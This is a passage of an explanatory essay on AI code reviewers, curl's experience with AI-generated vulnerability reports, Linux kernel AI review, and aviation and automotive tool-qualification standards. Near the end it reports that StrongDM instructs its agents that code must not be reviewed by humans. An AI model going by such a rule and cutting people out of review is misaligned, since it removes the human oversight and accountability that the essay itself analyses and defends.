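Clinton replies that Anthropic uses many agents with narrow tasks, which "do not share biases and blindspots". Narrow tasks help if a general reviewer would have run out of attention before reaching a problem. An agent that starts afresh can also avoid a false assumption that the author's agent made. But agents built on the same model may still misjudge the same code, and Clinton gives no measurement of how often their mistakes coincide.

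Using models from different companies is a better-supported reply. In tests by Yang and colleagues, the best single model missed 58 of the 265 flaws, while only 24 got past all of the top four models, each from a different company. Some of this gain may come from having more reviews, and four reviewers will raise more false alarms. Still, a team that wants an AI reviewer to approve its agents' code has good reason to choose a different model from the one its agents use.

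*Autonomous Code Review* (Shakhabov, 2026) tested that arrangement on 12 real problems from GitHub projects. A model from OpenAI or Anthropic wrote a solution, a model from the other company reviewed it, and the first model could then revise its work. Each combination ran twice on each problem. Of the 48 planned runs, 40 finished, and the review never changed whether a solution passed the hidden tests. Four solutions passed both before and after the review, and the other 36 failed both times.

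The result is a reason not to assume that a second model will fix the first one's failures, but it is not strong evidence that review is useless. The reviewer had one turn and could not run code or open other files. For nine of the problems, the models received only a title, so even a good reviewer might not have known what the solution should do. The sample was also tiny, so a reviewer that could fix one failure in five would still have about a 7 per cent chance of fixing none in 12 independent attempts. The experiment included no human reviewers for comparison and gave no tool the power to approve.

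Supporters of automatic approval also point out that human reviewers miss bugs. Clinton notes that security flaws regularly reach users despite human review. But human review is useful if people find different bugs from a model, as they did in CRBugBench, even if they find fewer.

Tests and other fixed checks don't inherently share a model's blind spots, but they can when a model writes them. If an agent wrote Ana's feature without reading the single-use rule, it would probably not write a test for that rule either, and both the tests and the AI review would pass. Ben could close this gap without reading all forty lines of code by using the feature request to write one test in which a customer tries to use the same voucher twice.

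## How open-source maintainers handle machine-generated reports

Open-source maintainers can't control which AI tools outsiders use on their code, whereas Meta and Cloudflare choose their own AI reviewers and can adjust them or switch them off. Anyone can download open-source code, run an AI model on it and send the maintainers the result, perhaps without checking it. The maintainers, many of them volunteers, then have to find out whether the report is true.

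A machine-generated report is formally only advisory, but ignoring it is risky because it may describe a vulnerability, a bug that an attacker could exploit. The best-documented case is curl, a tool and code library for transferring data over networks. It runs on more than 30 billion devices, according to SC Media's *Curl fixes 18 vulnerabilities, including a 25-year-old bug*. Opponents of AI often urge curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, to ignore reports made with AI. In *ignore the slop* (2026), he replies that doing so would leave its users exposed to real flaws.

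Maintainers don't always make the final decision on what counts as a vulnerability. The curl team assigns the entries for its own code in the CVE programme's public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, but a reporter can appeal if the team refuses to assign one. Stenberg (2026) gives this in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* as a reason the team can't simply dismiss every minor vulnerability.

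### From a report to a published repair

Suppose Ana's shop had published its checkout code, and a stranger's AI tool reported the false alarm about negative prices. Ana would first try to reproduce the problem by creating a 150 per cent voucher, and the database would reject it. The stranger could have run the same test on a working copy of the shop and dropped the report.

A successful reproduction doesn't prove that anyone can reach the bug in normal use. A script that passed a 150 per cent discount straight to the price calculation would produce a negative price every time, although no customer could do the same. Stenberg (2025) recounts in *A new breed of analyzers* that in September 2025 a researcher correctly described a flaw in curl's support for an old way of logging in to file servers. Nobody could trigger the flaw because the surrounding code was broken in another way. The team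 did not register a vulnerability, but it removed the feature.

If an attacker could reach the bug, the curl team judges how serious it is. The project's disclosure policy has four severity levels, from low to critical, based on how hard an attack would be, what access and settings it would need, and what damage it could do. The team treats anything below low as an ordinary bug. According to Stenberg's *Scrutinize our assessments*, maintainers record these decisions as public labels on less serious reports, and anyone can argue for a different grade.

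The team then either fixes the bug or explains why it rejects the report. For a vulnerability, it also writes an advisory that lists the affected versions and publishes the CVE entry with the next release. Stenberg (2025), in *From suspicion to published curl CVE*, says the initial assessment alone takes from hours to several days and usually involves several people.

Stenberg asks reporters for a short explanation in their own words, a script that triggers the problem, a proposed patch and the earliest affected version. Writing the explanation forces reporters to check that they understand the flaw. The script shows that the behaviour is real, and developers can turn it into a test for the repair. Maintainers need that test, so they have to write the script themselves if the reporter leaves it out. A patch helps even if it is only 80 per cent complete.

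### False reports and the end of curl's bounty

From April 2019, curl paid people through the HackerOne platform for finding vulnerabilities. By October 2024 it had received 477 reports. About 15 per cent described vulnerabilities, 19 per cent other bugs and 65 per cent neither, according to figures that accompany Stenberg's post *The end of the curl bug-bounty*. The team could usually dismiss a bad report within minutes.

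Language models made bad reports longer and more convincing. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) shows one that named a nonexistent function and included an invented debugging session for a crash that never happened. By July 2025, about a fifth of the year's reports were what Stenberg called AI slop, and only about 5 per cent of all reports had turned out to be genuine vulnerabilities.

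Three or four members of the seven-person security team spent between half an hour and three hours each on every report, a total of 1.5 to 12 person-hours. If one in twenty reports described a genuine vulnerability, the team would spend 30 to 240 person-hours for each one it found.

The bounty paid roughly $500 for a low-severity vulnerability, which gave people a reason to send doubtful reports. If an AI-written report costs its sender $5 in time and model fees, sending it is worthwhile when it has more than a 1 per cent chance of earning the reward. If the sender must also spend $50 on a working reproduction, the threshold rises to 11 per cent. The sender does not pay for the maintainers' time in either case.

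LWN describes what Stenberg tried before giving up on the bounty. A form that asked reporters to declare their use of AI worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. Banned reporters could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped a little. He also considered charging an entry fee, but rejected it because international payments would create more work and the fee could deter people with genuine findings.

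The bounty ended on 31 January 2026, after paying more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. Ending it also took income away from skilled researchers such as Harry Sintonen, who had earned $29,620 for 25 reports by October 2024. The project moved its reporting to GitHub at the same time, but found GitHub's tools inadequate and returned to HackerOne in March without bringing back the rewards.

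False reports then almost disappeared, though perhaps not mainly because the bounty ended. Other projects saw the same improvement, and Stenberg mainly credits better AI tools, according to Elektroniktidningen's *New problem*. The bounty can't fully explain the earlier surge either, because Ruby, Node and Rails also paid bounties and HackerOne's figures showed no comparable rise in reports there.

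### When most reports became accurate

Stenberg had credited useful AI-assisted findings before the bounty ended. In autumn 2025, researchers using two AI analysers, ZeroPath and Aisle, sent curl a list of 809 possible problems. Stenberg reported in the 17 October 2025 issue of his newsletter, *Daniel's week*, that about 15 per cent were real and that the team had fixed them. According to ZeroPath, this was a considerable achievement because curl's developers already ran several conventional analysers continuously and dealt with every warning.

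By May 2026, AI analysers had led to between 200 and 300 fixes in curl, including fixes for probably a dozen or more vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*, says that outside reports were arriving at twice the 2025 rate and that the share of them confirmed as vulnerabilities had recovered to 15 or 16 per cent. In an informal poll, people from 27 other projects, including Firefox, Django and the Linux kernel, said they saw the same trend.

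| Reports to curl | Number | Vulnerabilities | Other real bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2019 to October 2024 | 477 | 15% | 19% |
| 2025 | Two to four a week | Under 5% | No figure |
| Spring 2026 | More than one a day by May | 15–16% | About 43% |
| Anthropic's Mythos scan, May 2026 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Anthropic's OSS Scanner, November 2026 | 45 | 5 (11%) | 36 (80%) |

The 43 per cent figure is an average for 2026 before the November batch. At one report a day, the spring figures work out to about four real problems a week, up from about 0.6 a week in the years to October 2024. The team spent less time disproving false reports but had about seven times as many real problems to fix. In a post that Willison (2026) quotes in *26th May 2026*, Stenberg wrote that his wife had raised concerns about his working hours for the first time.

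The curl team refused all vulnerability reports in July 2026, except from customers who pay for support, so that its members could rest. The release of 14 October was due to fix 24 vulnerabilities, a record for one release cycle, according to *Daniel's week* for 9 October 2026. Later that month, curl received about ten new reports a day, according to *Daniel's week* for 24 October 2026. Every recent report had involved AI to some extent.

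Pull requests became a burden later than reports did. In January, Stenberg said they caused little trouble because around 200 automated jobs tested each one before a person needed to look at it. No such tests exist for a written claim that curl is insecure. By October, AI-assisted pull requests had risen steeply, and some contributors did not seem to understand the code they were submitting. The project now limits each person to two open pull requests, whether or not they use AI.

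### Large searches by AI companies

An AI company that searches a project for vulnerabilities has the resources to check its findings before sending them, but it still may not know what the project considers a vulnerability. In May 2026 somebody with access to Anthropic's Mythos model scanned curl and sent a report listing five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. The model had checked each one against the source code. After several hours of work, curl's security team agreed that one was a vulnerability, of low severity. Three of the others described behaviour that curl's documentation already explained, and one was an ordinary bug. The report also listed about twenty other bugs, with very few false alarms.

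In September, Luna Tong of Anthropic reported a far more serious flaw, which let a malicious server run its own code on a computer that was uploading data to it. The report included everything needed to reproduce the attack. The team confirmed the flaw within hours, rated its severity high and brought the next release forward by two weeks.

This persuaded curl to join OSS Scanner, Anthropic's free scanning service for important open-source projects. On 5 November the service sent 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once, with scripts to reproduce them and, in many cases, a suggested patch. Stenberg (2026) reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the team confirmed five, all of low severity, and judged 36 to be ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs. The last claim was the opposite of the truth, and following its advice would have introduced the vulnerability it described.

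The precision of these reports was therefore 91 per cent for bugs but 11 per cent for vulnerabilities. The second figure depends partly on what curl counts as a vulnerability, and the project was deliberately raising its standard for low severity at the time. The maintainers who set that standard have a reason to set it high, because each vulnerability brings them extra work. But they graded these reports in public, where anyone could object.

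Some of the suggested patches were almost exactly right, but more often a person had to study the report and write the fix. Eleven of the 41 real problems were still open on 18 November. Another 25 findings arrived in early December, and the team postponed them until after its release on 9 December, according to *Daniel's week* for 5 December 2026. Stenberg has said that curl may leave the programme if the findings remain this trivial.

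OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, was much larger. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that an unreleased model found 2,300 candidate bugs in October. OpenAI reproduced 1,700 of them and built 948 working attacks that give an ordinary user full control of the machine. The search cost about $1.2 million. OpenAI says it is working with kernel developers to report the bugs and submit patches, starting with the most critical.

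Because OpenAI reproduced the bugs itself, kernel developers have less to check. But even at two hours of a maintainer's time per bug, the 1,700 bugs would take 3,400 hours, or about two years of full-time work. Some of the findings may also duplicate other people's. During the ten days of the search, other contributors patched more than 100 kernel bugs of the same kind and discussed about 300 more in public.

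### AI review of Linux kernel patches

Kernel developers also receive machine-generated findings about new code. They send proposed changes, called patches, to mailing lists, and the maintainer of each part of the kernel decides which to accept. Sashiko, the Google-funded AI reviewer whose hit rate kernel maintainers disputed, reads these patches and publishes its reviews on a website. *Lessons from building Sashiko, an agentic code review system* (Gushchin and Brewer, 2026) argues that review has always limited the speed of large open-source projects more than writing code has.

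In March 2026, Sashiko's developers were preparing to e-mail reviews to the parts of the kernel whose developers asked for them. In the mailing-list thread *mm/huge_memory* (2026), Roman Gushchin, who developed Sashiko, said the maintainers of BPF, which runs small programs inside the kernel, had suggested sending reviews to the patch's author and the BPF list, but not to the maintainers or the general lists. The author would then deal with false alarms before a maintainer had to read them.

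Andrew Morton, who maintains the kernel's memory-management code, proposed requiring patch authors to respond to Sashiko's feedback. Other maintainers, particularly Lorenzo Stoakes, objected, as Alden (2026) reports in *The role of LLMs in patch review*. Morton's main argument was that the first rule is not to add bugs. One participant in the thread accused him of imposing the requirement without discussing it with the maintainers under him. Another thought Sashiko should stay optional unless it was better than the maintainers.

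The disagreement depends partly on how often Sashiko is wrong. Its developers initially estimated that fewer than 20 per cent of its findings were false alarms, many of them debatable, according to ETN's *Tekoäly tarkistaa nyt Linux-ytimen koodia*. If 20 per cent were false, errors were independent and each review had three findings, 49 per cent of reviews would contain at least one false alarm. Authors required to answer every finding would then have to rebut a false one in about half of reviews. That might take only a few minutes each time, which would be worthwhile to catch a serious kernel bug, but Stoakes was also concerned about the burden on maintainers.

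Some findings may be correct but unrelated to the author's work. bexelbie found that about 85 per cent of Sashiko's findings concerned the submitted patch or its direct interactions with existing code. But one author in five also received reports of older bugs. Most reviews contained no such reports, while the others often contained several, as LWN's *Exelbierd* notes. A duty to answer every finding could therefore leave a few authors responsible for investigating other people's bugs. Morton's rule would be easier to defend if it covered only problems that the patch introduces.

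Sashiko also couldn't process replies from patch authors. In June, a developer who had submitted a series of 37 patches complained that it had reported an optimisation as missing when a later patch in the series added it. Sometimes it flagged things that the developer had already explained in the description. The developer regretted being unable to get a revised review by replying. Gushchin had earlier asked maintainers for examples of false alarms, and said he hoped to address the common ones even if he couldn't fix them all.

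Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, supported using such tools. Ferreira (2026), in *Linus Torvalds rebukes anti-AI stances in the Linux kernel code review process*, reports that during a dispute over Sashiko in July, he described AI as a tool and "clearly a useful one". That settled whether kernel developers may use AI reviewers, but not whether every patch author must answer them.

AI-written patches put a separate strain on maintainers. One reviewer gave up memory-management duties because of the time lost to poor patches, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties*. An AI reviewer could help by catching faults in such patches before people read them, if reading its comments doesn't take up the time it saves.

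### Secrecy, deadlines and unpaid work

Researchers traditionally report a vulnerability privately and agree to an embargo, keeping it secret while developers fix it. The embargo protects users only if nobody else finds the flaw in the meantime. Willy Tarreau, who maintains HAProxy, a program that distributes internet traffic among servers, has seen the same flaw reported several days in a row. In a LinkedIn discussion quoted by Elektroniktidningen, he argued that embargoes are pointless for vulnerabilities that widely available tools can find.

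Since 26 October 2026, curl has handled low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities in public from the start. More than 90 per cent of reports in recent years were below high severity. Stenberg hopes that outsiders will help to assess reports and check fixes before a release. Previously, researchers ran AI models on each published fix and quickly found related mistakes it had missed.

Stenberg concedes that the new policy gives attackers more time to exploit a flaw before users have a fixed version. Even a finished fix can take weeks to reach users. Hackaday describes a serious kernel flaw that developers had fixed by mid-October but still affected two major Linux distributions, Ubuntu and Red Hat, on 31 October. Tarreau's argument is therefore stronger for flaws that attackers would find easily anyway than for those that take an expensive search to find. Curl keeps its most serious cases private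 no matter who finds them.

The early results for curl are encouraging. *Daniel's week* for 14 November 2026 reported that people had submitted more than 50 reports in public, and *Daniel's week* for 21 November 2026 reported that volunteers were taking on some of the bugs and proposing fixes. If the team decides that a report describes only an ordinary bug, it can change the label and leave the discussion where it is. But reviewing the volunteers' work also takes time, and Stenberg says the total work per report has not shrunk.

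Reporters and maintainers can also agree on the facts of a bug but disagree about how to classify it. In one case, curl could wrongly accept a security certificate for a web address that began with a dot. The team fixed this in December 2025 but refused to register a CVE, because such addresses don't work on the ordinary internet and an attack would need several other unlikely conditions. In February the reporter appealed to MITRE, which asked curl for its reasons three times before siding with the project in June.

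The reporter had a reasonable case for a CVE, since the entry would have warned people with older versions about a faulty security check. Stenberg replies that security teams around the world have to assess every entry and install updates, so entries for risks that nobody will meet waste their time. Reporters can't always predict which bugs a project will consider worth a CVE. Stenberg himself says that people, like AI models, have trouble telling bugs from vulnerabilities.

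### Rules on AI use, proof and bans

Some projects have begun to write rules for machine-generated contributions. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites a study by Hora and Robbes in which 118 of the 1,000 most popular GitHub repositories had a policy on AI. Of those policies, 78 per cent allowed AI-assisted contributions, 51 per cent required people to disclose their use of AI and 74 per cent required human involvement.

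Disclosure can help a maintainer decide how closely to look, but it is hard to enforce. Once people had a reason to hide their use of AI, they stopped answering curl's question about it honestly. Stenberg now says that how somebody found a problem hardly matters. Every report to curl now involves AI, so a label would no longer distinguish good reports from bad ones. Posch (2026) reports in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* that the Linux kernel dropped its requirement to tag AI-assisted work in October 2026.

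A rule requiring proof is easier to apply because maintainers can run a script without knowing who or what wrote it. The rule also used to filter out careless reporters, since building a reproduction took skill and time. AI models can now produce one after a prompt or two, so the rule limits the number of reports less than it did. Proof also can't establish severity, as the 45 findings from OSS Scanner showed. For that reason, curl also asks for a brief explanation in the reporter's own words, though a model could write that too.

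Bans suit people who repeatedly send invented reports. When curl ended its bounty, it said it would continue to ban and publicly ridicule them. Both measures could also punish an honest beginner, and Stenberg has acknowledged that many senders of false reports believed they were helping. Limits on volume, such as curl's limit of two open pull requests, don't require the project to judge anyone's motives, but they slow down a careful contributor who has ten good fixes ready.

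Such defences may make it harder for newcomers to join a project. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites a study of 294 repositories by Afroz and colleagues, in which the merge rate for one-time contributors was 18 per cent lower than the researchers would have expected without AI-generated contributions. Stricter rules and worse submissions could each have caused part of the difference. At curl, the tighter rules have not kept newcomers away. By late November 2026 the project had merged code from more than 200 people that year, a record for one year, and many of the new contributors had used AI.

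## Who answers for a decision that a tool has made

If Ben approves Ana's pull request and customers later find that they can reuse a voucher every day, the shop can ask Ben what he checked. If an AI reviewer approved it, somebody else has to explain the approval. The aviation and car industries dealt with a similar problem long before AI reviewers existed. Their standards let developers rely on a tool without checking its output only if somebody has first shown that the tool is trustworthy.

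### Tool qualification in aviation

Developers of aircraft software usually follow DO-178C, a 2011 standard that sets objectives for writing and checking code. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) accepts DO-178C as one way to meet US airworthiness rules. It also accepts DO-330, a companion standard on tool qualification, the process of showing that a developer can rely on a tool in a particular project.

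Under DO-178C, a developer must qualify a tool that eliminates, reduces or automates a required activity if nobody verifies the tool's output. The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020), a paper by a user group for DO-178C and related standards, gives the compiler as an example of a tool that needs no qualification. Developers already test the program that a compiler produces.

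Verifying the output of a tool that looks for errors requires someone to confirm its findings and to do the review that the tool replaced. If Ben checks the crash and the negative-price alarm and then approves the change, he has verified two findings but has not established that the rest of the code is sound. To do that, he would have to review all forty lines himself, which would give him a chance to notice the reusable voucher.

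When a tool does need qualification, the amount of evidence needed depends on what the tool does and how much harm the software could cause. Lawford's *Tools, Evidence, Arguments & Standards* sets out the tool qualification levels (TQLs), of which TQL-1 is the most demanding. Software level A is for code whose failure would have the worst consequences.

| Criterion | What the tool does | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
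|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Produces part of the aircraft's software, so it could introduce an error | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| 2 | Checks the software, and the developer uses the result to drop or reduce another activity too | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| 3 | Checks the software and replaces only that check | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

An analyser that replaces a manual check of coding style falls under criterion 3. In Lawford's example of criterion 2, a developer uses a mathematical proof that code meets its requirements to justify skipping unit tests. *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document* (Pothon, 2013) explains why criterion 2 can require stronger evidence. DO-178C relies on successive checks so that one can catch what another misses, and criterion 2 covers tools that let a developer remove one of them.

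TQL-1 has 76 objectives, TQL-4 has 38 and TQL-5 has 14. At TQL-5 the developer needs no evidence of how the vendor built the tool, but must define what the tool must do in the project and show that it does it. If a vendor cannot supply the evidence for TQL-4, Pothon notes, the developer may qualify the tool at TQL-5 and keep the other check, which leaves the tool with less authority.

### Tool confidence in road vehicles

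ISO 26262, the safety standard for electronic systems in road vehicles, first classifies a tool by the damage its malfunction could do. A tool has impact class TI1 if there is an argument that its malfunction could neither introduce an error into a safety-related part nor fail to detect one. Every other tool is TI2. The developer then judges how likely people or other checks are to prevent or detect the malfunction. Detection class TD1 means high confidence that they will, TD2 medium confidence and TD3 anything less.

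Together these determine the tool confidence level (TCL). A tool in TI1 or TD1 is at TCL1 and needs no qualification. A TI2 tool is at TCL2 if it is in TD2 and at TCL3 if it is in TD3, and both levels require further evidence. Siemens, which sells engineering software, attributes this scheme to the 2018 edition of the standard. The classes are not defined by percentages, so two assessors could disagree about whether the same human review provides high or medium confidence.

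### An AI reviewer under both standards

Both standards predate AI reviewers, so the classification below is an interpretation that a certification authority could dispute.

| Arrangement | Aviation | Road vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| The tool comments and a person reviews all the code | No qualification | TCL1 |
| The tool comments and a person checks only the comments | Criterion 3, TQL-5 | TCL2 or TCL3, unless later tests would catch its errors |
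| The tool approves in place of a person | Criterion 3, TQL-5 | TCL2 or TCL3, unless later tests would catch its errors |
| The tool approves and the team also drops some tests | Criterion 2, TQL-4 or TQL-5 | TCL3 is more likely |
| The tool repairs code and nobody checks the repair | Criterion 1, TQL-1 to TQL-4 | TCL3 is more likely |

The second and third rows have the same result because both standards depend on whether people verify the output. If people have stopped reading the rest of the code, a reviewer that only comments needs as much evidence as one that approves. A team that calls its AI reviewer advisory would therefore have to show that people still review the code.

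An AI reviewer would struggle to meet TQL-5, even though that level sounds lenient for a tool that replaces a human reviewer. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of a program that searches code for errors, explains that qualification requires a document setting out the tool's intended behaviour and the limits of what it covers. A static analyser's makers can list its rules, but a recall of 72 per cent on a benchmark measures only how often an AI reviewer finds bugs, so a developer can't use it to predict which kinds the reviewer will reliably find in the next change.

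According to *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), a developer who changes a qualified tool must analyse which parts of the old evidence still hold and renew the rest. *ESBMC* warns that any release that changes the tool's capabilities may need requalification, and that developers must make sure they use the qualified version. Keeping to a qualified version would be hard with a hosted AI reviewer if the vendor could replace the underlying model at any time. An ordinary software team could apply the same principle by repeating its observe-only trial after the model changes.

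A second tool can sometimes verify the first. Lawford describes a toolbox that sends the same question to two separate proof programs, and concludes that the toolbox needs qualification but the programs do not. Two AI reviewers would check each other less reliably, because different models can miss the same bugs.

The car industry is already trying AI checks alongside human review. *Generation and Verification* (2026) describes an assistant that writes and verifies code in active projects at the car-parts supplier AUMOVIO. Developers used the verification function most, and ran it on their own existing code as well as on generated code. They did not fully trust the output despite its good scores, and wanted to know when the automated verdicts were reliable.

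### Rules that call for a second person

Most software has no equivalent of DO-330, but several security rules specify who must review or approve a change. PCI DSS, the security standard for organisations that handle payment cards, could apply to Ana's checkout. Version 4.0.1, from 2024, allows a team to review custom code manually, automatically or both. For a manual review, the reviewer must know secure coding and must not be the code's author, and management must approve the change before release. An AI reviewer could plausibly count as an automated review. But the standard separately requires documented approval by authorised parties for changes to live systems, and a cautious company would name a person to give that approval.

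SLSA, a framework for protecting software from tampering, is stricter at the highest level of its source code requirements. At that level, version 1.2 requires two trusted people to agree to each change to a protected branch, and the author can be one of them. An AI's approval cannot replace either person's. If Ana writes the voucher code, Ben's approval is enough, but if an agent submits it under its own account, two people have to approve it. The lower levels do not require a second person.

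In its voluntary *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet*, the non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) advises teams to give every AI-generated change a human owner and to require a developer's explicit approval before merging it. The approval is supposed to mean that the developer has reviewed and understood the change. OWASP warns against substituting AI approval for human review. It also recommends recording who approved each change and which tool and model version produced it.

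Debian, a volunteer project that produces a widely used version of Linux, voted on the use of AI tools in August 2026. Debian's *General Resolution* (2026) records eight proposals, ranging from a ban to acceptance with conditions. The winning proposal neither endorses nor prohibits AI tools. Under it, contributors are responsible for everything they submit and should understand, review and test AI-assisted work. They are encouraged but not required to disclose their use of AI. It beat its closest rival, a proposal to ask contributors to disclose substantial AI use, by 203 votes to 148.

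OWASP's human review rule covers only AI-generated code, and Debian's resolution doesn't require a second reviewer, although Newman and colleagues describe both organizations as requiring human review of all pull requests. A Debian contributor could use an AI reviewer's approval as extra evidence, but not in place of their own review. For automated actions that affect many packages, Debian wants prior discussion and a human overseer who remains accountable for the process and its output. The overseer need not approve each action separately.

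A rule that requires a second person to review code also becomes ambiguous when an agent writes it. If Ana asks an agent to write the voucher feature and then approves the result, she could count as an independent reviewer or as an author approving her own work. In an analysis of public GitHub projects, *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* found that the developer who had started the agent was the only person to examine 40.1 per cent of agent-written pull requests. The comparable figure for pull requests by people was 21.5 per cent. Whether agents' pull requests appeared to get more or less independent review than people's depended on whether that developer counted as an independent reviewer. A team that wants two people to understand each change should therefore treat whoever started the agent as the author of the change.

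### What is lost without a human approver

The simplest argument for human approval is that a tool cannot bear the consequences of a mistake. A company can ask a human reviewer to explain a decision, retrain them or take away their right to approve code, and the reviewer knows this while reviewing. None of this would matter to an AI reviewer. OWASP therefore holds the developer who accepts the code responsible, even if an AI wrote it. *AI-driven Software Development* (2026) also recommends that people keep the power to approve changes, especially those that affect security, architecture or live systems. It suggests showing reviewers which parts of a change AI helped to write and what task the AI received, so that they can check the request as well as the code.

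Responsibility may also make people work more carefully. Newman and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Alami, Jensen and Ernst, which found that AI review tools weaken the collective accountability of peer review. One reason was a lack of reciprocity. Ana and Ben review each other's code, so each has a reputation to protect and may later need the other's patience. Ana has no such relationship with an AI reviewer. This explanation is plausible because Mosier and colleagues found that people check more when they feel accountable.

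Interviews by Newman and colleagues show how both reviewers and authors can avoid responsibility when they use AI. One developer said that a reviewer can now blame the AI for a criticism, while the author can reply that they don't know why the AI wrote the code that way. Another avoided running AI reviews on colleagues' pull requests because whoever started the review would have to verify its comments. If a bot posted the same comments automatically, somebody else would have to verify them.

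In the survey, 49 per cent of respondents said authors were more often unable to explain or justify a change than before AI-assisted coding, and 26 per cent said less often. Sixty-two per cent agreed review now felt less like an opportunity for mentoring, while 19 per cent disagreed. Half said review had become less useful for learning new ways to code, and 28 per cent disagreed.

Respondents were more divided on whether review had become less valuable for understanding the codebase. Forty-three per cent agreed and 38 per cent disagreed, a difference that could be due to chance. Some interviewees felt strongly about it, and one was reluctant to let an agent take over because reviewing was their main way of knowing what was happening in the product. If several people stop learning this way, a company may discover during an emergency that nobody understands the failing code.

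These are opinions from a single company, and respondents were asked what had changed since people began writing code with AI. Their answers don't distinguish the effects of AI authors from those of AI reviewers. Mentoring could decline simply because an agent wrote the code and there is no junior author to teach. Still, when a tool approves a change automatically, a second person loses a chance to learn something, even if the tool finds every bug.

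### Responsibility for a policy

Supporters of automatic approval can reply that human approval often provides little of this. At the company that set out to double its output, people approved about half of all pull requests without comment. A silent approval may follow careful reading, but an interviewee in the study by Newman and colleagues said many people rubber-stamp changes. Forty-seven per cent of respondents said they now fell short more often of the thorough review they wanted, while 19 per cent said they did so less often. A required approver who has no time to read a change is formally responsible for the decision but cannot explain it any better than the tool can.

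Help Net Security's *Debian developers rejected an LLM ban and left disclosure voluntary* makes a similar criticism of Debian's resolution, which depends on human review. It cites the security company OX Security's analysis of more than 300 repositories, which found that AI-written code was no worse, line for line, than human-written code. The problem was the volume of AI-written code, because reading, running and arguing about code are the first things a hurried team gives up.

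Responsibility can instead rest with a person who decides which changes the tool may approve, examines a sample of its decisions and can reverse them or withdraw its authority. Anthropic's sampling of automatic approvals fits this model. Aviation practice partly supports it too, because a developer can use a qualified tool without having a person check each result. The developer answers for the decision to use the tool and for the evidence supporting that decision. But aviation requires the evidence in advance, whereas sampling merged changes reveals problems only after the merge.

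The difference matters at high volume. Suppose a tool approves 1,000 changes a day, of which 1.5 per cent contain a serious bug, and the policy's owner spends five hours a day reading ten of the approved changes. If the owner recognises half of the bugs in the sample, they will find a bad change about once every 13 days, and about 200 bad changes will merge in that time. The owner can answer for the rules and the overall error rate, but can't explain why a particular bug got through.

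That may be enough for changes the company can easily undo. If a misspelt label slips through, somebody corrects it and perhaps adjusts the policy. But reversing a change can't recover leaked customer data, and the shop may never get back the money lost to reusable vouchers. For changes that carry risks like these, the owner needs either evidence before the tool gets its authority or a person to read the code before it merges.

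The arrangement also requires a named owner with enough time and authority to do the job. If a platform team writes the policy, a security team takes the samples and only a product manager can suspend the tool, each can blame the others after a failure. When someone discovers that the voucher can be reused, the shop should be able to say who allowed automatic approval in the promotions folder, what evidence they had and when they last checked it. An approval from a colleague who never opened the file would provide none of this information.

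### Companies that exclude human review

A few companies have gone beyond automatic approval of low-risk changes. Newman and colleagues say that OpenAI and StrongDM, which sells software for controlling access to company systems, have built "factories" in which agents develop software with little or no human involvement. StrongDM's instructions to its agents include "Code must not be reviewed by humans."

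StrongDM tests the software's behaviour instead. By its own account, it writes scenarios that describe what a user should be able to do from start to finish, and keeps them outside the codebase so the coding agents can't tailor the code to them. Language models judge how often the software would satisfy the user. StrongDM has also built imitations of outside services such as Slack and Jira, so it can run many scenarios without using the real ones.

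StrongDM's approach treats a coding agent much as aviation developers treat a compiler, whose output they test without reading it. However, DO-178C also requires checks on the source code that goes into the compiler, and StrongDM's rule excludes people from that step. StrongDM also relies on language models to judge the results, so a model could accept behaviour that a user would not. In aviation, that model would need qualification unless somebody checked its judgements.

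Testing behaviour can catch bugs that reviewers miss, including the reusable voucher, if somebody thought to write the right scenario. People in such a company still decide what the software should do and which failures to test for, so they can answer for a missing scenario even if they never see the code. They would find it harder to explain a failure that no scenario covers, because nobody would have learned how the code works by reviewing it.
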